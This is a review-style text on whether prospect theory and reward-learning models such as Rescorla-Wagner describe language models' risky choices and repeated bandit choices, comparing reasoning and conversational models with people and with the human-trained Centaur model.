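Researchers originally inferred prospect theory's value function from choices, but they can also try to measure it by asking how good or bad an outcome would feel. Marks and Vollberg asked the language models to rate wins and losses from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They treat the ratings only as a mapping from outcomes to words about feelings and don't claim that the models feel anything.

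When each outcome had its own prompt, the ratings were an extremely curved function of the amount, with exponents from 0.01 to 0.37, so even small sums often got strong ratings. Gains also got stronger ratings than losses of the same size, which Marks and Vollberg call silicon gain amplification. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50 but losses of the same size at about −26. Llama 3.1 70B was a partial exception, because it rated losses more strongly than gains for amounts below about £2. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally.

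The pattern mostly disappeared when the two models in the additional conditions rated all outcomes in one list. The exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the advantage for gains vanished for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5. This may be partly because GPT-5 nano gave the amount itself as the rating in 25 of its 30 runs, such as +12 for winning £12. The list format can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also became closer to linear, with exponents of 0.34 to 0.56, when the models answered one question at a time and could see their earlier answers.

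Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have learned the asymmetry from human language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. The base model Llama 3.1 405B also showed the asymmetry, so post-training is probably not the only cause. This evidence is preliminary because the base model received an older prompt that didn't mention the 50% probability.

A choice model built from the ratings usually predicted choices less well than models based on money. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 when it could see its previous answers, and even there prospect theory did better once the researchers fitted it separately to each simulated participant (a BIC of 819 against 985). Ratings and choices may still come from the same valuation, because a choice always involves a comparison, and the asymmetry in the ratings also tended to fade when the language models could compare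 outcomes.

### Which models can the equations fit at all?

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*. They gave seven language models 35 pairs of lotteries that Tanaka and colleagues had designed to measure prospect-theory parameters in people, and sampled each pair 256 times. They counted a fit as reliable if predicted choice rates differed from the observed ones by at most 20 percentage points on average and the pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. This pseudo-R² measures improvement over a coin toss, which is an easier baseline to beat than the agent's own choice frequency.

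| Language model | σ | λ | γ | Average error (points) | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 13 | 0.23 |

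Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B fail both criteria. Among the five models that pass, Qwen2.5 7B has a λ at the lowest value the fit allowed, and GPT-5 Mini has one at the highest. Only the other three have usable estimates, which range from 0.57 to 1.50, compared with a human benchmark of 2.63 for the same lotteries.

The other parameters are also hard to interpret because the choice rule has no β. This in effect fixes β at 1, so σ and γ also have to account for random choices. In one pair, the safer lottery has an expected value of 19 and the riskier one 174.5. With linear value and β = 1, the predicted rate of choosing the riskier lottery is nearly 100%, but at σ = 0.5 it falls to 88%. An agent that values money linearly but errs 12% of the time on this pair would therefore appear to have strongly curved utility. Taken literally, Qwen2.5 7B's γ of 3.65 would mean that it treats a 50% chance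 as 13%, but γ may be this extreme only because such a value lets the equations produce nearly random choices.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with words. To find each word's numerical equivalent, they first offered each model a choice between a p% chance of $100 and, for example, a "likely" chance of $100. The equivalent of "likely" was the p at which the model chose each option half the time. They report that the models broadly agreed on the order of the expressions, but some of the equivalents are very strange. The equivalent of "likely" was 65% for Qwen2.5 32B but only 5% for Qwen2.5 7B, for which "unlikely" was 20%.

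They next rewrote the lotteries using pairs of verbal expressions whose numerical equivalents had roughly the right ratio, and refitted the five open-weight models. The curvature σ changed little for most models, but λ changed a lot. For Mistral 7B, λ was originally 0.57 and ranged from 0.01 to 2.26 after the rewrite, depending on which options used words. When both options used words, the two models that had failed the criteria for fit passed them, while Qwen2.5 32B, previously one of the best fits, failed.

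This is good evidence that the parameters are unstable, but it doesn't show that replacing probabilities with words changes how a model treats losses. In the first rewritten version, only lotteries without losses had their probabilities replaced. The parameter λ doesn't apply to those lotteries, yet Mistral's estimate still fell from 0.57 to 0.01. This could be because the parameters were estimated jointly or because the prompts included earlier choices. Some of the rewritten lotteries were also incoherent. For Llama 3.1 8B, a 30% chance of winning 40 and a 70% chance of winning 10 became "likely" and "almost certain", although only one of the two could happen.

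### Framing and the wording of scenarios

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, argues that language models show the effects prospect theory predicts, but that these effects depend on the story around the gamble. The experiment tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each model played a decision-maker, such as a coach or a head of state, and chose among three options with the same expected value: a certain 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points. Each story had two versions, one describing a chance to gain and the other a threat of loss.

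The study tests the prediction that people take more risks when they face losses. If the models do the same, they should choose the safe option less often in the loss version. The study doesn't estimate λ, which relates to a different prediction.

| Scenario | Safe choices, loss version | Safe choices, gain version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8% | 89% |
| Border dispute | 25% | 68% |
| Maritime crisis | 24% | 55% |
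| Business merger | 66% | 62% |
| Trade route | 88% | 82% |
| Career change | 87% | 42% |

Three scenarios show the predicted effect, two show almost none, and the career scenario clearly reverses it. The sports scenario had by far the largest effect, although Payne emphasises in the abstract that military scenarios had far larger effects than civilian ones. No single value of σ can produce both the sports and career results, so a curve fitted to one scenario would predict the wrong direction in another.

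Even the sports result is weak evidence for prospect theory. In the gain version the game is tied, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who cares only about winning should take more risks when far behind, whatever the shape of their value function. The same reasoning appears in GPT-4o's output, which describes the riskiest option as the only realistic chance of affecting the result. Because the two versions describe different situations, the result does not show a pure framing effect, which requires the same situation to be described in different words.

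The framing effects vanished in Payne's control, which used mathematical notation. In nearly every run, GPT-4o and o3 responded that the options were equally good. Payne concludes that the bias is in the language of the scenarios. But the prompt defined value as linear and asked for the option with the highest expected value, which excluded prospect theory. A fairer control would remove the story without specifying a value function. When the instructions required a single choice, both models always chose the certain option, as most of Marks and Vollberg's models did with ties.

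### Why the studies disagree

The same model could produce both studies' results, so their conclusions are mostly compatible even though they look contradictory. Payne's options always have the same expected value, so a model that maximises expected value has to choose on some other basis, such as the story. In Marks and Vollberg's task the expected values usually differ, and most of the models then choose by expected value.

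Instructions about reasoning probably matter too. Wang and colleagues told their open-weight models to answer directly, and told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values. They wanted the quick, intuitive answers that economists seek from people. Marks and Vollberg also asked only for the choice, but they didn't forbid calculation, and reasoning models could reason before answering. Wang and colleagues' approach may show how a model chooses without arithmetic, but it is a poor guide to how a deployed system chooses when it is free to calculate.

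The equations of prospect theory often describe language models' choices well once researchers refit the parameters, but human loss aversion does not carry over to the models. I think the second conclusion is safer because it holds across several studies whose gambles combined possible gains with possible losses, while a good fit can come from curvature or from the way a model breaks ties.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested newer models on 50:50 bets without losses. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred a 50% chance of 20 tokens to a sure 9 but not to a sure 10, which fits maximizing expected value and choosing the sure option in a tie. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. When the options weren't tied, some models still gave up expected value to avoid a low outcome if, in the story, it would close a bridge or lead to the seizure of a bank. Rephrasing the prompt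 hardly changed this.

Their results also challenge the value function itself. They offered bets that paid either half or one and a half times their expected value, and raised that expected value from $10 to $10 million. The sure amount that Claude Opus 5 found equally attractive was about 5% below the expected value at $10 and about 15% below it at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5 the discount grew from 10% to 24%. With the power function and undistorted probabilities, the ratio of this sure amount to the expected value is

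[0.5·0.5^σ + 0.5·1.5^σ]^(1/σ)

A fixed σ implies the same percentage discount at every stake. A discount of 5% corresponds to σ ≈ 0.6. No positive σ gives a discount above 13.4%, so the larger discounts would require probability weighting or a different curve. A σ estimated from bets of a few pounds could therefore badly underestimate how cautious these models are when millions are at stake.

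## Why do reasoning models and conversational models fit differently?

Prospect theory's equations fit some language models almost perfectly and others poorly, partly because developers trained the models differently. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models and conversational models choose differently between the same gambles. They compared 20 language models and 360 people in the United States with an agent that always maximises expected value.

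The whole study rests on three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair had a version with gains and a version with losses of the same size. The researchers either stated the odds or showed two lists of past payoffs, 20 or 100 entries long, drawn at random using those odds. They also swapped the order of the options and asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. Each language model received 324 questions, and each person answered six.

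### Two clusters

Seven of the 20 models were frontier models, defined here as widely used systems from major developers. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro formed one cluster, and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 formed the other. Choice rates correlated above 0.8 between models in the same cluster, and typically at 0.6 or less between models in different clusters. The clusters stayed the same when the opening words of the prompt changed.

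The three reasoning models had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with the expected-value agent, while the four conversational models were all below 0.5. None of the models chose much like people, since the highest correlation with the human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reasoning models were further from people than the conversational ones.

Conversational models err differently from people. They were strongly affected by which option came first and by whether the prompt described gains or losses. People and reasoning models were much less affected by either.

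The correlations also depend heavily on the gambles. People's choices correlated with the expected-value agent's at only 0.14, which Ge and colleagues attribute to having picked gambles that bring out human departures from expected value. On the 9,831 problems that Liu and colleagues used, the human correlation was 0.48. In the first pair, the better option is only about 1% better, so a chooser that ignores the difference looks irrational but loses almost nothing.

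### Stated odds and lists of outcomes

Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they read them. Ge and colleagues tested a simpler version of learning from experience, in which the chooser reads a finished list of outcomes. They call the resulting difference in choices the description-history gap.

All seven frontier models chose less like an expected-value agent and more like people when they were given lists of outcomes instead of stated odds. The change was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models also changed a lot, so a small change isn't a general property of reasoning models. Many models came closer to expected value with 100 outcomes than with 20, which suggests that the length of the text wasn't what kept them from following it.

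People moved the other way, coming closer to the expected-value agent when they saw lists. This may be because the lists posed a different problem. In the first pair, the true expected values differ by 0.36, but the difference between the averages of two independent 20-outcome lists has a standard deviation of about 15. Chance therefore largely determines which list has the higher average, and the gap is usually far larger than 0.36. If the expected-value agent uses the lists' averages, as the close fits for reasoning models suggest, many of the list questions were easier than the originals. There were also only four lists of each length, so chance could have influenced the results.

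Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Both requests moved Claude Haiku 4.5 away from expected value. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. The order of the answer may matter, because the prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, and a conversational model that writes the letter first has chosen before it does any arithmetic. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate letter-first answers from explanation-first ones.

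### What three gambles can say about the parameters

The main fits use the version of prospect theory with separate choice-consistency parameters (β) for gains and losses. The table shows the estimates for stated odds, and its last two columns show how well the fitted equations predicted held-out choice rates.

| Chooser | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses | Correlation, stated odds | Correlation, lists |
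|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
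| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Prospect theory's equations fit the reasoning models best, but this is weak evidence that a theory of human choice applies to them. The theory reduces to expected value when σ, λ and γ all equal 1, so its equations can also describe an agent with none of the human tendencies they were built to capture.

GPT-5.1 and people have almost the same σ and γ, and Ge and colleagues conclude that their risk preferences and probability weighting are similar and that the real difference is in consistency. But the small difference in γ is enough to reverse the preference in the second pair of gambles. With σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, an 80% chance of 5,000 is worth slightly more than a sure 3,500. With γ = 0.79, it is worth slightly less.

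Very different parameters can also predict the same preferences. The estimate of σ for GPT-5.1 is 0.87, but its 95% confidence interval, 1.28 to 1.35, excludes that value. The likely reason is that σ = 0.87 with γ = 0.81, σ = 1.33 with γ = 1.16, and σ = γ = 1 all predict a preference for the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs. As with other near-deterministic choosers, these solutions fit the data almost equally well, so resampling can move the estimate from one to another.

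The human estimates are even less stable. In standard prospect theory, with λ and a single β, the estimate of σ for people falls from 0.87 to 0.04 and that of γ from 0.79 to 0.13. Taken literally, the lower values mean that winning $100 is worth only 1.2 times as much as winning $1, and that a 10% chance and an 80% chance both get a weight of about 1.1%. The two versions have the same mean squared error, 0.004, but the first describes people as ordinary choosers who are erratic about losses, while the second describes them as almost insensitive to amounts and probabilities.

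Even the finding that people choose erratically about losses is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the human β for losses runs from 0.01 to 189. The human and model βs also measure different things. Ge and colleagues pooled the 360 people into one set of choice rates, so a 50% rate could come from people who choose at random or from two equal groups who firmly disagree. A language model's rate comes from asking the same system ten times.

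The clusters are much more reliable than the parameters because they come directly from the choices. But three pairs are too few to show how far the split extends, and the only mid-range probabilities are 33% and 34%.

### Training or calculation?

Open-weight models allow a closer comparison, because developers sometimes release a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model. In three such pairs, the fitted equations predicted the reasoning version's choices better than the conversational version's. The table gives the correlation between predicted and observed choice rates.

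| Model | Conversational, stated odds | Reasoning, stated odds | Conversational, lists | Reasoning, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5's developers specialised its reasoning version for mathematics, and that version's choices also moved from the conversational cluster to the reasoning one. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference. The pairs support this better than comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-4.1 would, because those two models differ in many undisclosed ways.

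Olmo's developers also released checkpoints from the three stages of post-training, which used example answers, then comparisons between answers, then problems with checkable solutions. With stated odds, the 7B reasoning model reached a correlation of 1.00 after the first stage, and the later stages changed almost nothing. With lists, the correlation was only 0.61 after the first stage and rose to 0.96 after the second. Ge and colleagues see no systematic effect of the later stages and suggest that the example answers cause most of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. That seems right for stated odds, but the second stage may also have mattered for lists.

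Mathematical training may not fully explain the difference. The conversational Olmo 3 7B starts from the reasoning version's first checkpoint, so it had already learned from worked reasoning before its developers retrained it to answer as an assistant. After that retraining, its fit with stated odds fell from 1.00 to 0.80. The model may have stopped writing out multiplications such as 0.8 times 5,000 before it answered. It is unlikely to have forgotten how to do them.

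Two other studies support this explanation. Liu and colleagues asked conversational models from 2024 to predict a person's choice, either directly or after reasoning step by step. The correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and the option with the higher expected value rose from 0.41 when it answered directly to 0.93 when it reasoned first. Its training was the same in both cases, and only the opportunity to calculate changed. For the direct answers, the best of 18 behavioural models was a mixture in which GPT-4 Turbo sometimes used the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them.

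Mikaelson and colleagues tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with their built-in reasoning modes turned off. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount. An agent that maximises expected value and takes the sure option in a tie switches from the gamble to the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens. The full-size GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The earlier models came closer to 9.5 when the prompt asked for reasoning first or showed all the sure amounts together. Both changes make the calculation easier.

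By GPT-5.6, the full-size model's choices had converged on expected value without its reasoning mode. So for simple gambles, the split between reasoning and conversational models may depend partly on how recent the models are. Conversational models from 2024 or 2025 needed to work through the arithmetic step by step, but newer ones may not.

### Where expected value gives no answer

If reasoning models choose by calculating expected value, they should be less predictable when the prompt doesn't supply the numbers. *Sparks of Rationality* provides some evidence from testing whether language models obey four axioms of rational choice: they can rank any two options, their rankings don't go in circles, their preferences don't jump abruptly when the odds change slightly, and they don't reverse a preference when both options gain the same extra component. Models with thinking switched on obeyed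 the axioms more often than models without it.

The detailed tests used Qwen3-4B, a small model. When thinking was on and the odds were stated, it switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher. Its fitted utility curve was nearly straight, and it distorted probabilities very little.

It departed from standard theory, and sometimes from human behaviour, on three other tasks:

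- **Unknown odds.** It strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance, although the prompt gave no reason to think the unknown odds were worse. People also avoid unknown odds, but usually less completely.
- **Owning and buying.** People typically ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Qwen3-4B did the opposite, with selling prices below its buying prices. *Sparks of Rationality* suggests that training for helpfulness may encourage fair prices over self-serving ones.
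- **Waiting.** It required less compensation for longer delays, when a sensible chooser would require more. The larger Qwen3-8B didn't show this reversal, though it discounted short delays only weakly.

None of these tasks can be solved by multiplying stated payoffs by stated probabilities. The model has to assume the missing odds, the value of an object or how much waiting matters, and its assumptions may not resemble a person's.

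Instructions can also override the expected-value calculation. When the prompt asked Qwen3-4B to act as if afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When asked to act angry, it sometimes gambled even though gambling had the lower expected value. In these cases, the model's written reasoning was still calm in tone, and the model used the emotion as a premise. A cognitive model fitted only to choices under neutral prompts would not predict either change.

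Newer and larger models can reason toward a cautious choice without any such instruction. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to manage a teachers' pension fund and choose between a certain annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. When the certain return was 6%, Claude Opus 5 noted in one answer that the gamble had a higher expected return of 7%, but rejected it because the fund had fixed obligations and a shortfall would harm retirees. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, while most of the other models stayed close to expected value in nearly all of them. The written reasons may not be the real causes of the choice, but the result shows that a reasoning model can calculate the expected value correctly and still not choose the option that maximizes it.

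### Predicting people

The evidence so far mostly concerns language models' own choices, but post-training also affects how well they predict people's choices. Liu and colleagues tested this with the same models from 2024. In the table, a higher correlation and a lower error mean better predictions.

| Model | Correlation with people, direct answer | Correlation, step by step | Squared error, direct answer | Squared error, step by step |
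|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Reasoning step by step raised the correlation with people for every model, but for three of the four it also raised the error. Both can happen because people do favour the option with the higher expected value on average, but not nearly as reliably as the models predict. If 65% of people choose the better gamble, a prediction of 100% has the right direction and a large error. (GPT-4o is an exception probably because its direct answers came from a single run, which made them noisier.)

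People seem to make a similar mistake about each other. In another task, the models saw someone choose one set of sweets over others and judged how strongly the choice showed that the person liked a particular sweet. Choosing it over two others together, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with a human ranking, and both closely matched a theory that assumes the chooser is rational. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why a language model's overly rational choices can look human to people.

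The largest comparison is by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw and every answer. They measured how much probability a language model assigned to each human answer, given everything before it in the transcript. They compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions.

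Post-training made the predictions worse in all three families. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for conversational models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added image processing. The effects are small by the usual conventions, but almost every comparison went in the same direction. Across four generations of Qwen, the gap between base and conversational models grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

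One explanation is that post-trained models assign too much probability to their top answer. If 70% of people choose A, a model that predicts 70% has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.61, while one that predicts 99% has a much worse 1.39. Both have the same accuracy because both predict that A is the more common choice. Overconfidence alone would therefore leave accuracy unchanged, but Binz and colleagues found that post-training lowered accuracy too, so post-trained models also more often favour an answer that people didn't give.

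This method reads the probabilities directly from the transcript, so a reasoning model has no chance to reason. The comparison therefore shows how training changed the network, but little about what happens when the model writes out its steps. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with new data from 591 people who each completed several tasks. On the tasks about risk and delay, reasoning made the predictions of people considerably worse. The negative log-likelihood for Qwen3-8B was 1.03 as a base model and 1.52 with reasoning, and for Qwen3-14B it was 1.03 and 1.40.

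Simple gambles may be an exception, at least by one measure. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. The post-trained version predicted people better in about twice as many pairs as the base model did. But the study scored the models by correlation, which doesn't penalise predictions that are too extreme. As in Liu and colleagues' data, a model can track which gambles are more popular and still badly overstate how popular they are. A post-trained model might therefore be preferable for ranking options, but less reliable for estimating the share of people who would choose each one.

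### Centaur

Training after the base stage can also make a model more human-like, if the training data are human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, an earlier collection of more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They left the original network unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size. Training scored the model only on the human responses, so it learned to predict what people did and not to reproduce the instructions.

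On participants it hadn't seen, Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for the particular experiments, including a version of prospect theory. This is like giving each human response a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

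Predicting new participants in a familiar experiment is fairly easy, so the researchers also changed the experiments. Centaur still did better than the original Llama when a task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, when a choice between two options gained a third, and when the task was logical reasoning, which the training data had excluded. In a separate test, it predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's moves with only 35%. Centaur had apparently learned something specific to people, not just how to predict choices in general.

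Centaur also outperformed its base model by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on the parts of Psych-201 that were new to it. Binz and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training isn't a problem in itself. The usual kinds reward correct or helpful answers, and human answers are often neither. But Centaur's advantage doesn't extend to every new dataset. On the risk and delay tasks in Asano and colleagues' data, their Centaur model scored 1.07, slightly worse than the ordinary Qwen3-8B base model at 1.03. The model they trained themselves on the new tasks scored 0.99.

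Describing the participant in the prompt did not replace this training. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, education and nationality, the effect on predictions of individual responses was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations.

### Predictable models are often unlike people

When language models choose between stated gambles, the ones that are easiest to predict often choose least like people. The four-parameter equations predicted GPT-5.1's choice rates almost perfectly, and better than they predicted people's, because GPT-5.1 followed expected value, which people often don't do. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities would predict its choices almost as well as prospect theory does.

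The relationship isn't strict. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B was both more predictable than the conversational version and slightly more like people. Larger open-weight models also tended to resemble both people and the expected-value agent more than smaller ones. A model can also be unlike people and still be hard to predict. GPT-4.1 was a poor match for people, expected value and the fitted equations.

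How abruptly a model switches between options also matters. People usually shift gradually towards a sure amount as it rises, but most of the recent models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested went from always gambling to never gambling within a single step. Predicting such a model's choices requires little more than knowing its switching point. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched more gradually in several settings, so β remains useful for them.

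A switching point that is sharp in one setting can be different in another. Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and at 7.8 when choosing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.5 in both cases. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending only on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts. That change made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

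## Do models of human reward learning describe repeated choices?

In the gambles so far, the prompt gave the odds or a list of past outcomes. Often, though, the only way to learn what an option pays is to choose it. Psychologists study this kind of learning with bandit tasks, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The participant repeatedly chooses between two or more machines with unknown payoffs, often a hundred times or more, and sees what the chosen machine pays each time. Choosing the machine that has paid best so far is called exploitation, and trying another to learn about it is called exploration.

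### The Rescorla-Wagner model

The standard model of this behaviour comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who published it in 1972 to explain how animals learn from rewards and punishments. Each option has a value V, which usually starts at zero. After the chosen option pays a reward r, its value moves part of the way towards that reward:

V(new) = V(old) + α·[r − V(old)]

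The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the chooser received and the reward it expected. The learning rate α sets how much this error changes the chooser's expectation. The chooser learns nothing when α = 0 and uses only the latest reward when α = 1. The softmax rule then turns the values into choice probabilities, with β controlling choice consistency.

Suppose that α = 0.2 and β = 5, and that each machine pays either 1 or nothing.

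| Trial | V(A) | V(B) | Probability of A | Choice | Reward | Prediction error | Updated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | A | 1 | 1 | V(A) = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 73% | A | 0 | −0.20 | V(A) = 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0 | 69% | B | 1 | 1 | V(B) = 0.20 |

On the fourth trial, the model picks A 45% of the time, slightly less often than B. The value of the option not chosen stays the same in this plain version but fades in the "forgetting" version that Zhu and colleagues analyse.

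The learning rate α and the choice consistency β are hard to separate early on. After a first win of 1, the log-odds of repeating the choice are β·α, so a slow but consistent learner looks the same as a fast but noisy one. Only longer sequences of wins and losses can distinguish them.

### Choosers that hardly ever switch

Wang and colleagues fitted this model to the choices of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and the study's β estimates were at or near their upper limit of 5. The prompt describes a space explorer who looks for gold by choosing between Planet X and Planet Y. In one version, both planets yielded gold on 25% of visits. In the other, one planet yielded gold on 75% of visits and the other on 25%. Each run lasted 100 trials, and the language models had to answer with a single token.

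When the planets were equally good, people visited each about half the time. The language models also averaged about half, but only because they settled on different planets in different runs. At the strictest sampling setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. They started with Planet X in nearly every run, and an early win there was often enough to make them stay with it. When one planet was better, the models chose it on 95% to 98% of trials at the same setting.

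The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 for equal planets and between 0.17 and 0.33 for unequal ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the language models learn slowly, but the ceiling on β was too low to fit such consistent choices. With equal planets, when a run keeps visiting one planet, that planet's value settles near 0.25. Even if the other planet's value is zero, a β of 5 predicts a return visit only 78% of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini stayed after 97% of their losses, which would require a β of about 14.

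The low learning rates may be part of the same misfit. If β can't rise any further, the equations can fit such a weak response to losses only with a small α. Wang and colleagues found that α was highly reliable across runs, but it could be reliable without measuring how quickly the language model learns.

The ceiling on β also hides the effect of temperature. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 should halve β, but most estimates stayed at the ceiling. The exception was Gemini with unequal planets, where β dropped to 0.93.

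A reward-learning model might describe these runs better with a term for repeating the last choice regardless of its reward, which Wang and colleagues suggest trying. They did not fit a rival model or report scores for held-out choices, so their fit summarizes the data but does not test whether the model predicts new choices.

### A model that predicts well and simulates badly

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, ran a harder test on data from 2025. Their language models played an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computer opponent decides whether to inspect. The researchers compared a reward-learning model with a fixed strategy that does not learn and two models of players who track the opponent.

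The reward-learning model scored best for DeepSeek's chat model and for GPT-4.1 under ordinary prompts. The score estimates how well a model predicts choices it was not fitted to. The researchers then simulated choices with the reward-learning model and compared them with the language models' actual choices.

| Chooser | Worked, observed | Worked, simulated | Switched, observed | Switched, simulated |
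|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.4% | 66.2% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.8% | 59.1% | 4.4% | 9.1% |

The simulated employees worked most of the time, while the real language models almost always shirked. The learning model can still score well because it is given the language model's true history before each prediction. If a language model has shirked forty times in a row, a learning model that has seen those rounds will predict that it shirks again. In a simulation, the learning model learns from its own choices instead. It occasionally works, gets rewarded for it and drifts away from shirking, which the real language models never did.

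In the model that performed best for people, players anticipate how their own choices affect the opponent. Simulated players chose "work" 35% of the time, close to the 34% in the human data.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports the same gap for a model that only repeats earlier choices, like the one in Wilson and Collins's example. In the same study, Centaur, the language model trained on human choices, played by itself in a task where the better machine changes from time to time. Centaur shifted only weakly toward the newly better machine, and its behavior varied widely between runs. A model that predicts the next human choice well therefore may not play the whole game like a person.

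### Two kinds of exploration

A softmax chooser explores only when randomness makes it pick the option with the lower value. Psychologists call this random exploration, and a lower β means more of it. People also explore on purpose by picking options they know little about, which is called directed exploration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured both kinds in language models and people (*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, 2025).

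Their learning rule tracks an estimated value V for each machine and an uncertainty S about that estimate. The learning rate is no longer constant, because a chooser who knows little should learn more from each payoff. In their two-machine task it is 0.91 for a machine's first payoff, 0.48 for the second and 0.32 for the third. The probability of choosing machine k is proportional to

exp(β·[V(k) + φ·S(k) + κ·R(k)])

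where R(k) is 1 if k was the previous choice and 0 otherwise. A positive φ is a bonus for uncertainty, so it measures directed exploration, and a positive κ is a bonus for repeating oneself.

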